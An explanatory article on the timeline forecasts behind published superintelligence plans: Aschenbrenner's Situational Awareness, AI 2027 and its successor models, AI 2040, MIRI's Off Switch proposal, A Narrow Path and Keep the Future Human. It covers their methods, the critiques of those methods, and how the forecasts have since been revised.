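# Timeline beliefs in published plans for the transition to superintelligence

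## What is a timeline belief, and which plans contain one?

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and since 2024 researchers, campaign groups and the companies themselves have published proposals for what governments and companies should do before and during its arrival. These transition plans differ widely, from a race that the United States has to win to a worldwide stop that could last for decades, but each contains a belief, stated or not, about when superintelligence or something close to it would arrive.

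People in the field call such a belief a timeline, which differs from the everyday sense of a list of events in order. Someone who expects AI to match human professionals in 2031 has a 2031 timeline, and someone with "short timelines" expects it soon. The level of capability matters as much as the year, because three people could quote the same forecaster accurately and report three different dates. She might expect AI that can replace a company's programmers in 2029, artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2031, and superintelligence in 2033. AGI means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though the exact threshold varies by plan.

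### Medians, modes and takeoff

Almost all forecasters spread their probability over many years, and there is more than one way to summarize that spread as a single date. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2028, 20% in 2029, 12% in 2030 and 8% in 2031, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades and the possibility that it never arrives. Her modal year, the single most likely one, is 2029. Her median date, by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is the end of 2031. The median is later than the mode because AGI could be delayed by decades but can't arrive earlier than now, and the probability on those late dates moves the median later without changing the mode.

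*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario in the field, narrates the arrival of superhuman AI in steps of a few months or less. According to a note added that November, the title year was the one the team thought most likely at publication, and their median estimates were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's text to make it readable, said in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the team kept the year partly because it would have been annoying to change, and that readers might take the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

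In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario, later complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared its old modal year with a new figure of a different kind, the date its forecasting model gives when every input is set to its median value. The old mode was earlier than the old medians, so the comparison made the team's forecasts seem to have moved further than they had. The team conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

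A timeline also leaves out what happens after the milestone. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people describe it by how long it takes. Two forecasters might both expect AGI in 2031, but one expects superintelligence by the end of that year and the other not before the 2040s. They share a timeline but would want quite different things from a government. The usual reason for expecting a short takeoff is that AI as good as human researchers could take over the research that improves AI. *AI 2027* describes systems that go, within about a year, from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks, and considers it plausible that the actual takeoff would be up to five times faster or slower. The AI Futures Project considers takeoff at least as important to forecast as timelines, and thinks it gets far less attention.

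Writers use "takeoff" loosely. In their write-up of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) use it to mean a single event, the full automation of AI research and development. In the more common usage, that event comes near the start of takeoff.

### How a date gets into a plan

A plan can contain a timeline belief in four ways, which commit its author to different things. The plainest is a stated forecast, a claim about what will probably happen and by when. Forecasts vary in strength. A median date commits an author to even odds that the event will happen by then. Aschenbrenner (2024) calls his date for AGI "strikingly plausible" in the introduction to *Situational Awareness*, which is a weaker commitment, but he also states there without qualification what machines will be able to do by certain years.

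A company can also name a date because it is working towards it. OpenAI has set a target month and year for building an "automated AI researcher", its term for a system that carries out AI research projects on its own. OpenAI could miss that target without having made a false prediction. Firms rarely announce deadlines they think impossible, so the target is some evidence of the median date the company's forecasters would give. The evidence is weak because managers set ambitious deadlines to push their staff, and a company that is raising money has its own reasons to suggest it is close to its goal.

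"Could be as soon as" introduces a lower bound. Someone whose median for AGI is 2045 can honestly say that it could come as soon as 2030, and a late arrival wouldn't prove her wrong. People who repeat the claim can easily drop the "as soon as", which turns a lower bound into a forecast nobody made. But a lower bound is enough for some arguments. The AI Futures Project, for example, argues that AGI and superintelligence might come soon and that people should therefore prepare for them to come soon. A city doesn't need the median date of its next big fire to justify a fire brigade, though how much it should spend on the brigade depends on the probabilities.

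Finally, a plan may imply a date through how long its measures have to last. *A Narrow Path*, by the staff of the campaign group ControlAI, proposes rules meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Such rules make sense only if somebody might otherwise build it in that time, so the staff must consider that a real possibility. The length of the rules doesn't show whether they expect superintelligence in year three or year nineteen, although the demand that countries act immediately suggests an earlier date.

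### Why the date is a default

Most of these plans are meant to change the course of events they forecast. The year they give is therefore usually a default arrival date, meaning the year the capability would arrive if nobody adopted the plan's measures. The clearest example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the successor to *AI 2027*, which gives both a default date and a later one. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. The default arrival date is therefore 2030, not the year in the title, and the plan's measures account for the ten-year delay.

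Other plans refer briefly to a default course. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) writes that experts now disagree only about how many months or years AGI will take "if we stay on this course", and he argues for leaving that course. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write of a "default trajectory".

A plan that succeeds in slowing AI makes its own forecast look wrong. Suppose governments adopt Aguirre's caps on the computation used to train and run AI, and AGI hasn't arrived by 2035. Critics will say he raised a false alarm, and he can answer that the caps worked. The lack of AGI wouldn't show who was right, because his forecast was about what would happen without the caps.

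Other evidence might show whether the measures slowed AI. One could check whether AI was on the forecast path in the years before the measures took effect, or whether companies ever came near the caps, since a limit that nobody approached probably didn't stop anybody. This is a good reason to prefer forecasts with checkpoints to those that give only a final year. *AI 2027* does this well by describing 2025 and 2026 in detail, mostly by extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It says its predictions are concrete partly so that people can later judge who was right.

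These points apply less strongly to a plan that wouldn't slow AI development. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay ahead in a race, and success would leave his predicted date unchanged or bring it forward. The effect is reversed for a target like OpenAI's, because working towards the date would help bring it about.

### The plans

Aschenbrenner published his essays in June 2024. He thought only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, could see what was coming, and he wrote for readers outside that group. Axios described him in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) as a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team who had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He wants AI companies to protect their secrets from the Chinese state, and he wants the United States to keep its lead. He expects the work to end up in a government project because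 "no startup can handle superintelligence".

*AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a scenario with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Its five authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and insisted that the result was neither a recommendation nor an exhortation. It isn't strictly a plan, but it belongs with the plans because the same team went on to write one.

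Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list rather than another prediction. The plan calls on the major world powers, above all the United States and China, to agree on a slowdown that each side can verify. Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

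Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no single document of this kind. Its position comes from essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and from its advice to governments. It prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. Broadly, it wants development to continue with democracies in the lead, while governments test the strongest models and restrict exports of advanced chips. Barnett and Scher name Amodei and Aschenbrenner as sources for their scenario of an American national project to control AI worldwide, but warn that they may have misread the people they cite.

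OpenAI has also spread its plans over several documents. Its charter commits it to AGI "that benefits all of humanity", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company is aiming at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". In practice, OpenAI plans to keep building AI and to have AI do a growing share of the research, and it has set a date for one milestone, an automated researcher.

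The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000, worked on technical AI safety until 2023, when it turned to policy and public communication. Barnett and Scher, of its technical governance team, wrote their report in May 2025 for the American national security community and AI governance researchers. They describe four geopolitical scenarios and favor the one in which countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI work everywhere, and then use it to halt that work until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe.

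*A Narrow Path*, written by ControlAI's staff for policymakers in 2024, proposes three steps. First, national laws and new institutions prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Next, international bodies keep those rules from collapsing under rivalry between states. Only then do scientists work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

Aguirre, a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, published his essay in March 2025 for the public as much as for governments. He wants governments to track and cap computation, hold developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems, and regulate the rest by level of risk. Companies would build "Tool AI", systems that could be very capable but would never combine all three of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

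| Plan | Year | Kind of date | Central prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Stated forecast | Secure the labs, keep the American lead, prepare for a government project |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Stated forecast (a modal year) | None; a scenario with two endings |
| *AI 2040* | 2026 | Stated default, beside a deliberately later date | Verified slowdown between the United States and China |
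| Anthropic's essays and policy advice | 2024 onward | Lower bound in some places, forecast in others | Continue development with democracies ahead; government testing and chip controls |
| OpenAI's published plans | Several | Target | Continue development; automate AI research |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher of MIRI | 2025 | Loose forecast, plus a halt that could need decades | Build an Off Switch, then halt frontier AI |
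| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | Implied by a twenty-year prohibition | Prohibit superintelligence, then build international oversight |
| *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre | 2025 | Default forecast, drawn largely from other people's predictions | Cap computation, impose strict liability, build Tool AI instead |

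## Why does Situational Awareness expect AGI by 2027, and what does it build on that date?

Aschenbrenner gets his date by extending trends. He estimates how much of each input went into the progress from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to GPT-4 in 2023. He expects the next four years to add roughly as much again, producing another jump of the same size. He compares GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high schooler's, so the next jump would probably produce AI that outperforms people with PhDs.

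In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" to mean a system that could do all of his job or his friends' jobs, including the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He complains that others have watered down the term. Robots might take longer, and society might be slow to let AI into medicine or law, but neither delay matters much to his argument, because AI research happens on computers.

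### Counting to 2027

Aschenbrenner counts gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A 3x gain is about half an OOM and a 100x gain is two, so he can combine gains that multiply each other by adding their OOMs.

The first input is training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI used about 4×10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train GPT-2 and between 8×10²⁴ and 4×10²⁵ to train GPT-4. Aschenbrenner puts the increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Over the longer term, training compute has grown by about half an OOM a year, mostly because companies have spent more and partly because of specialized chips.

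The second input is algorithmic efficiency. A method that needs a tenth of the compute for the same result has the same effect as having ten times the chips. Aschenbrenner adds these gains to the raw compute and calls the total "effective compute". The best data come from image recognition, where efficiency improved by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, though with wider error bars. The leading companies have stopped publishing their methods.

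Aschenbrenner calls the third input "unhobbling", which means removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, letting a model work through a math problem step by step can help more than a tenfold increase in compute. On a set of tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, the same underlying GPT-4 model went from 5% to nearly 40% with further training, tools and supporting software. He can't put these gains on the same scale as the other two inputs, so he treats them as a bonus outside the sum.

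| Input | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs "very likely", 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (the sum) | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling (not in the sum) | Raw model to chatbot | Chatbot to an agent that works like a remote colleague |

At trend rates, compute and efficiency each add half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, which makes four OOMs in four years, a factor of 10,000. Situational Awareness's best guess is five, a factor of 100,000. The fifth could come from assuming a training cluster that costs around $100 billion, which the essay considers plausible rather than very likely, or from starting the count in 2022, when OpenAI says it finished the main training of GPT-4. The difference matters because the earlier jump took at least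 4.5 OOMs. Five OOMs would be enough for a second jump of that size, while four would fall slightly short and unhobbling would have to supply the rest.

A bigger problem is that the sum measures inputs, so it gives a date only if the same number of OOMs will again produce the same gain in ability. Critics object to putting school ages on a graph of compute as if they were units of compute. Aschenbrenner concedes that the comparison is "difficult and flawed", and that GPT-4 was far better than a bright teenager at some tasks and useless at others. He defends it by pointing to how people who bet against the trend have fared. When researchers released MATH, a test made of high-school competition problems, in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of it and professional forecasters expected slow progress. A year later the best model solved half, and by 2024 the figure was above 90%. That is a good reason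 to distrust confident claims that AI is about to stall, but much weaker evidence that five OOMs, rather than seven or nine, separate GPT-4 from an AI researcher.

Aschenbrenner took the supply of training text more seriously than any other obstacle. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), while a simple clean-up of Common Crawl, a huge archive of the web, left about 30 trillion. He thought there was "a very real chance" that progress would stall, but guessed that companies would get around the shortage by having models generate their own data and learn by trial and error.

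### From AGI to superintelligence

The forecast so far ends with AI that can do an AI researcher's job. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that companies would then run many copies of it. He supposes that by 2027 they will have tens of millions of chips, which could produce about a trillion tokens an hour at 2024 prices. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that is the output of nearly 200 million people. He sets half the chips aside for experiments and arrives at 100 million automated researchers, in place of the few hundred people who do this work at a leading company.

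He doesn't claim that progress would speed up in proportion. His argument requires a tenfold speedup, which would fit ten years of algorithmic gains, at half an OOM a year, into one. Those five OOMs would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from AGI.

The most serious objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and automated researchers would have no more chips than the humans they replaced. Aschenbrenner credits the best version of this objection to his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to a lack of compute, in which case millions of extra researchers wouldn't help much either. Aschenbrenner replies that until recently most academics weren't working on language models, that they don't know the companies' unpublished methods,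 and that they can't work at many times human speed. He also thinks automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments on bugs and bad ideas.

His reply shows that academics are a poor test case, but it doesn't establish the factor of ten. That figure rests on his finding it "hard to imagine" that so many tireless experts couldn't use the same chips ten times as well. He is more careful about the schedule, and includes a slower version in which AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, a factor of 3 or more one year later, and a factor of 10 only in 2028 or 2029. Superintelligence still arrives by about the end of the decade.

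### "This decade or bust"

Aschenbrenner used to be suspicious of putting so much of the probability of AGI in one decade. He changed his mind when he decided that people should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute AGI needs, and only indirectly about the year. He estimates that the 2020s will add more than ten OOMs, whereas improvements in ordinary computer chips used to add 1 to 1.5 a decade.

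Situational Awareness doesn't expect this pace of progress to last much past 2030, because most of it comes from gains that companies can make only once. Companies have gone from spending under a million dollars on a model to planning clusters that cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion, and there isn't enough money in the economy to repeat that increase. After that, spending can grow only about as fast as GDP. Chip designers have moved from general graphics processors to chips made for AI that calculate with less precise numbers, and by 2030 they will have used up most of the gains from specialization. Progress in algorithms is harder to predict, but research effort can't keep multiplying once most of the talented scientists who might work on AI already do.

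Suppose someone has no idea how hard AGI is and considers each of the next twelve OOMs above GPT-4 equally likely to be the one that produces it. If the world gets through one OOM a year for eight years and then one every four years, she puts two-thirds of her probability on the first eight years and the other third on the sixteen after that. The chance in any one year drops from about 8% to about 2% after the eighth year. She reaches this result without assuming that AGI is near, because most of the OOMs come in the first eight years.

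This is why the short window is part of Aschenbrenner's argument and not just a consequence of it. On his view, even readers who disagree with him about the median date should put the single most likely year late in this decade. Waiting also looks like a worse policy if he is right. A government that put off its preparations from 2025 to 2030 would be unprepared in the years when AGI is most likely to arrive, whereas if the chance were the same every year, those five years would be no riskier than any others. His argument also means that if the early 2030s pass without AGI, he can't just move the date back a few years, because by his own reasoning it "might be a long way out".

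### What he builds on the date

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects Washington to become seriously frightened around 2026 or 2027. He expects some form of national project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. The rapid acceleration of AI research would begin in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would follow by 2030. The state would not necessarily own the AI companies. They might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

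Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, but he also thinks the project is the only sane option. He argues that a private company can't keep out Chinese intelligence. He also expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and thinks no chief executive should command it. He adds that someone will have to make desperate decisions week by week during the year of acceleration, such as whether to delay a training run when safety tests are ambiguous and a rival is catching up. He allows that regulation "may be appropriate in worlds in which AI develops more slowly".

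That concession is about takeoff more than the date. If AGI arrived in 2045 and became superintelligent within a year, most of his case for the project would still hold, on a later schedule. The case would be much weaker if AGI arrived in 2027 but superintelligence took another fifteen years, because the government would have time to write rules and correct them. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a government takeover soon would make much of the current work on regulating AI companies irrelevant, but people who accept his date and not his fast takeoff have no reason to abandon that work.

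The prediction of a government takeover also depends on more than the technical forecast. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, another post on the forum, accepts that scaling will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but denies that a government takeover follows. The Manhattan Project is a good model if there is some hard step that the United States can keep China from reproducing. The post argues that the software that turns a model into an agent isn't such a step, since a few engineers at the author's startup built a decent version in months. Barnett and Scher object instead that a US national project would carry a high risk both of war and of losing control of the AI, so they see an early date as a reason to build the means to stop.

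Laboratory security has the most urgent deadline. In a June 2024 passage quoted by Axios, Aschenbrenner warned that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and that the failure would soon be irreversible. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he wants them to protect their work about as well as the military protects the B-21 bomber. The hurry makes sense if researchers are now discovering the methods that will produce AGI, but if AGI is twenty years away, most of today's secrets will be worthless by then. Companies would still need to secure their laboratories before anyone built AGI, but they could tighten security in stages, without yet imposing the invasive vetting and constant monitoring of staff that he thinks the endgame requires.

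The expected date of AGI affects Aschenbrenner's choice of measures most in electricity. He notes that a large nuclear plant takes a decade to build and an efficient gas plant about two years. He therefore wants the United States to burn natural gas, and calculates that about 1,200 new wells could supply a 100-gigawatt (GW) cluster. He would set aside climate commitments that stand in the way, or at least deregulate enough to build solar, geothermal and small nuclear plants quickly. He says he would prefer clean energy, and a date in the 2040s would leave time to build it. Even then, he would probably want the clusters in the United States rather than in Middle Eastern autocracies, because that preference depends on who controls superintelligence, not on when it arrives.

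Situational Awareness argues that an American lead of a few months could decide a war, and that the United States could use part of that lead to make AI safe. These reasons for wanting a lead would apply in any decade, though a later date for AGI would give China longer to close the gap.

### How the inputs have fared

Aschenbrenner's calculation runs to the end of 2027, which is still more than a year away, but we can already check whether the build-out is following his path. He expected the largest training cluster to draw about 1 GW around 2026, 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030. The 2026 figure looks about right. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the demand of a new data center at up to 1 GW, and the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2026), a Japanese research institute, reported in May that some sites under construction would use as much power as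 a city.

The later power figures look too high. The Institute for Progress (IFP) projected from American companies' plans that the largest clusters would need about 5 GW by 2030. That is a twentieth of Aschenbrenner's figure, and his trend would reach it in 2027. IFP also saw little sign that growth in training compute was slowing, and thought 5 GW would be enough to sustain that growth for five years because chips are improving. So his compute trend could continue even if his power forecast is too high. IFP didn't expect a shortage of training data to matter much before 2030, which supports his guess about data, the obstacle that worried him most.

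Forecasts of total power demand also fall short of his. He expected AI worldwide to use as much electricity in 2030 as the United States generates. Columbia Business School projects that American data centers will use about 425 terawatt-hours that year, up 130%. That averages 49 GW, or roughly a tenth of American generation. The Canon Institute for Global Studies reviewed dozens of reports and concluded that AI-related demand would require at least 75 GW of new generating capacity by 2030, and possibly 100 GW. He expected a single cluster to use that much. Forecasters have had to raise their estimates sharply before, as CSIS notes, so the gap may narrow.

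None of this weakens the case for 2027 much, since Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI. It weakens his "this decade or bust" claim more. If companies take until 2035 or 2040 to build what he expected by 2030, the orders of magnitude are spread over more years, and so is the probability of AGI.

DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, came close to the best American models with a fraction of the compute. CSIS describes speculation after its release that enormous data centers might no longer be what limits progress. Situational Awareness already assumes that algorithms get ten times more efficient every two years, so R1 does little to undermine its timeline calculation. R1 is a bigger problem for the paper's political argument, because a rival that can do more with fewer chips is harder to keep behind.

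His political forecast is harder to assess. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If true, this would confirm his warning about security, though it doesn't prove that the key breakthroughs have leaked. By then, a congressional commission on China had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", earlier than he expected the idea to take hold in Washington. But in July 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) still treated government control as a scenario to analyze, and described AI development as mostly private, with minimal oversight. He expected the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has only just begun.

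## How did AI 2027 reach its date, and how has the forecast moved?

The year in the scenario's title came from the judgment of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and the models that support it came later. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland began the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except "long-horizon agency", meaning work that takes many steps over a long time, and that companies mainly had to train it to do that. Lifland describes the timeline and takeoff models as mostly an explanation of the team's reasoning. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but the scenario kept its original year.

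A mistake in the models doesn't refute the date, because the date didn't depend on them. But people outside the team can't check Kokotajlo's intuition, whereas they can test the reasons he and his colleagues set out in the models.

### Two routes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI wouldn't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

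Their simpler method, time-horizon extension, starts from measurements by METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. In March 2025 the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, and the forecasters estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of working time, which would take ten doublings and, at that steady rate, arrive in December 2028. Lifland thought it would need ten working years, which would take about 16 doublings and arrive in the spring of 2031.

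The forecasters gave a 40 to 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes few new skills, while going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks is harder. On this curve, Jurkovic's ten doublings take 29 months and Lifland's 16 take 37, which moves their dates up to August 2027 and April 2028. The model then adds about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one because companies have better models than they have released, and shortens the whole path because AI would already be speeding up AI research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027.

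The second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. The best model scored about 0.6 in early 2025, a little below the median human expert after eight hours of work. The forecasters counted the test as saturated at 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. An AI that did this well could still fail at a company's real work, so they listed what would be missing and guessed how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Lifland's median guesses were:

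- 18 months for longer tasks
- 3 months for larger codebases
- 6 months for working without automatic feedback
- 3 months for handling several projects at once and learning a company's specialized work
- 7 months for speed and cost
- 5.5 months for anything he had overlooked

That comes to about 42 months, without counting any speedup from AI. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave much longer estimates for two of the gaps, allowing 18 months for working without feedback and nearly 15 for unforeseen problems.

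This method gave medians of 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three then adjusted for things the models left out, such as geopolitics, and ended at 2028, 2030 and 2033. These final medians were all later than 2027, but 2027 was among the most likely single years in every model.

### From coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, take the scenario's date for the superhuman coder, March 2027, as given. For each later milestone they estimate how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI's help and without more computing power for training. Then they estimate how many times faster the work would go with the AI available at that point.

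| Milestone | Median date | Date in the scenario | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5x |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best human researcher's job, faster and in many copies | July 2027 | August 2027 | 19 years | 25x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 95 years | 250x |
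| Superintelligence | April 2028 | December 2027 | – | 2,000x |

A superhuman coder writes code perhaps 100 times as fast as the human staff, but research goes only five times as fast because people still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Replacing the researchers too removes more of the delay. If research starts at 25 times the human pace and accelerates smoothly to 250 times, 19 years of human work takes about four months.

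The median is short, but the range around it is very wide. The 80% range for the 95-year step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The scenario reaches superintelligence four months before its authors' median. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

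### A curve that always reaches infinity

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a critique of the timeline models almost as long as the forecast itself. Its most damaging point concerned the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the number of doublings after *t* months is

n = ln(1 − 0.1t/4.5) / ln 0.9

and this goes to infinity as *t* approaches 45. The doublings get so short that infinitely many of them fit into 45 months. On this curve, before any other adjustment, a superhuman coder therefore arrives by December 2028 whatever time horizon it needs and whatever horizon AI has today. A reader who changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got 2026 as the likeliest time of arrival, though the median moved out to 2035.

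Someone can use such a curve to forecast a few years ahead without believing in infinite horizons, but the physicist found very little reason to prefer it to other curves that bend upwards. METR's data had only 11 points. Two different curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted them about equally well, but by 2030 one had gone to infinity while the other had reached a horizon of a few months. The original model also treated the 10% figure as certain, although it was among the inputs that affected its forecast most.

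Other objections concerned how the team had presented its work. The write-up of the second method shows a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores that reaches saturation in 2026, but the simulation used date ranges the forecasters had picked themselves. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Even the "exponential" version of the first method grew faster than exponentially once the model included AI's help with research. Team members had also shared a graph as the scenario's prediction, although the forecasting model hadn't produced it.

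Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid the physicist a $500 bounty, agreed that the graph was misleading and dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They defended using judgment where there were no data, because excluding every unmeasured factor would leave out some of the most important ones. They still thought theirs was the least bad model available. They also pointed out that without a built-in superexponential trend, the model gave a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland at first wrote that the critique wouldn't move his median much, and later edited the reply to say that it might.

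The critique shows that the output depended mostly on the forecasters' inputs, but it is weaker evidence that the date was wrong. To illustrate how many stories could fit the data, the physicist drew six curves, which put superhuman coding anywhere from under a year away to never. Most of them put it within ten years. That spread supports a wide distribution, which the forecasters already had, but it is a poor reason to dismiss early dates.

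Lifland had made some corrections in May, before the critique appeared, that another reader had suggested. The biggest was to allow properly for diminishing returns, the tendency of software improvements to get harder to find. His median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. The revised models still gave a roughly 25 to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

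The team also later found a bug in the code that made the speed-up from AI rise faster than intended. Halfway through the rise from 1.1x to 8.5x, the speed-up should have been 1.87x, but the code gave 3.06x. That error alone made the median about nine months too early.

### The rebuilt model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published on 30 December 2025, replaced both timeline models and the takeoff model. Its main coding milestone is the automated coder (AC), the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. This is easier to reach than a superhuman coder because an AC doesn't have to work at 30 times human speed.

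The model still extends METR's trend, but the extension depends on the inputs to research. Companies buy chips and hire people to build better AI, which then does some of the research. In the second stage, after the automated coder, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, until AI matches the best human researcher. The third stage covers the possible intelligence explosion after that.

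With Lifland's inputs at their median values, the old time-horizon model had reached a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model put it in December 2031, three to five years later. For the five-year difference, the AI Futures Project gives this rough breakdown:

- About two years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because of diminishing returns and the bug.
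- About one year came from slower growth in the leading company's computing power and workforce.
- About one year came from counting the chips that researchers need for experiments.
- About one year came from new estimates of other inputs, mostly those for the time-horizon trend.

Most of this shift comes from correcting old mistakes and omissions. The team says that improving the model changed its views more than anything it had observed since April. A reader in the spring of 2025 could therefore have made much of the same revision without any new evidence, and at most part of the shift is a sign that AI had slowed down.

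The forecast takeoff also became slower. In the old model, each doubling of the speed-up in research took about 30% less time than the one before, so progress accelerated faster and faster. In the new model's median case, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the one before, so takeoff depended more on growth in computing power. The new model still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median.

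Lifland adjusted the model's result, moving his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median, although his intuition was for an earlier date, with the events of *AI 2027* delayed by a year or two. The choice of curve still mattered a great deal. When Kokotajlo ran the model with a steady exponential trend, the automated coder came five years later, in 2034.

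### Back towards the present

Three months later, both forecasters reversed direction and moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its tests and measured new models, and the fast trend since 2024 had continued. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his to 4.5.

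Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change is much less well supported than the new doubling time. He had written in December that he didn't know whether the required horizon was one month or 100 years.

That uncertainty is one reason the team looked for another trend to extend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at a leading company. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the quantity that grows is the uplift minus one. If it doubles at a constant rate, the wait for an automated coder is

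months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an automated coder at an uplift of 20x. The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At 5 months each, that is 21 months, or from mid-August 2026 to May 2028.

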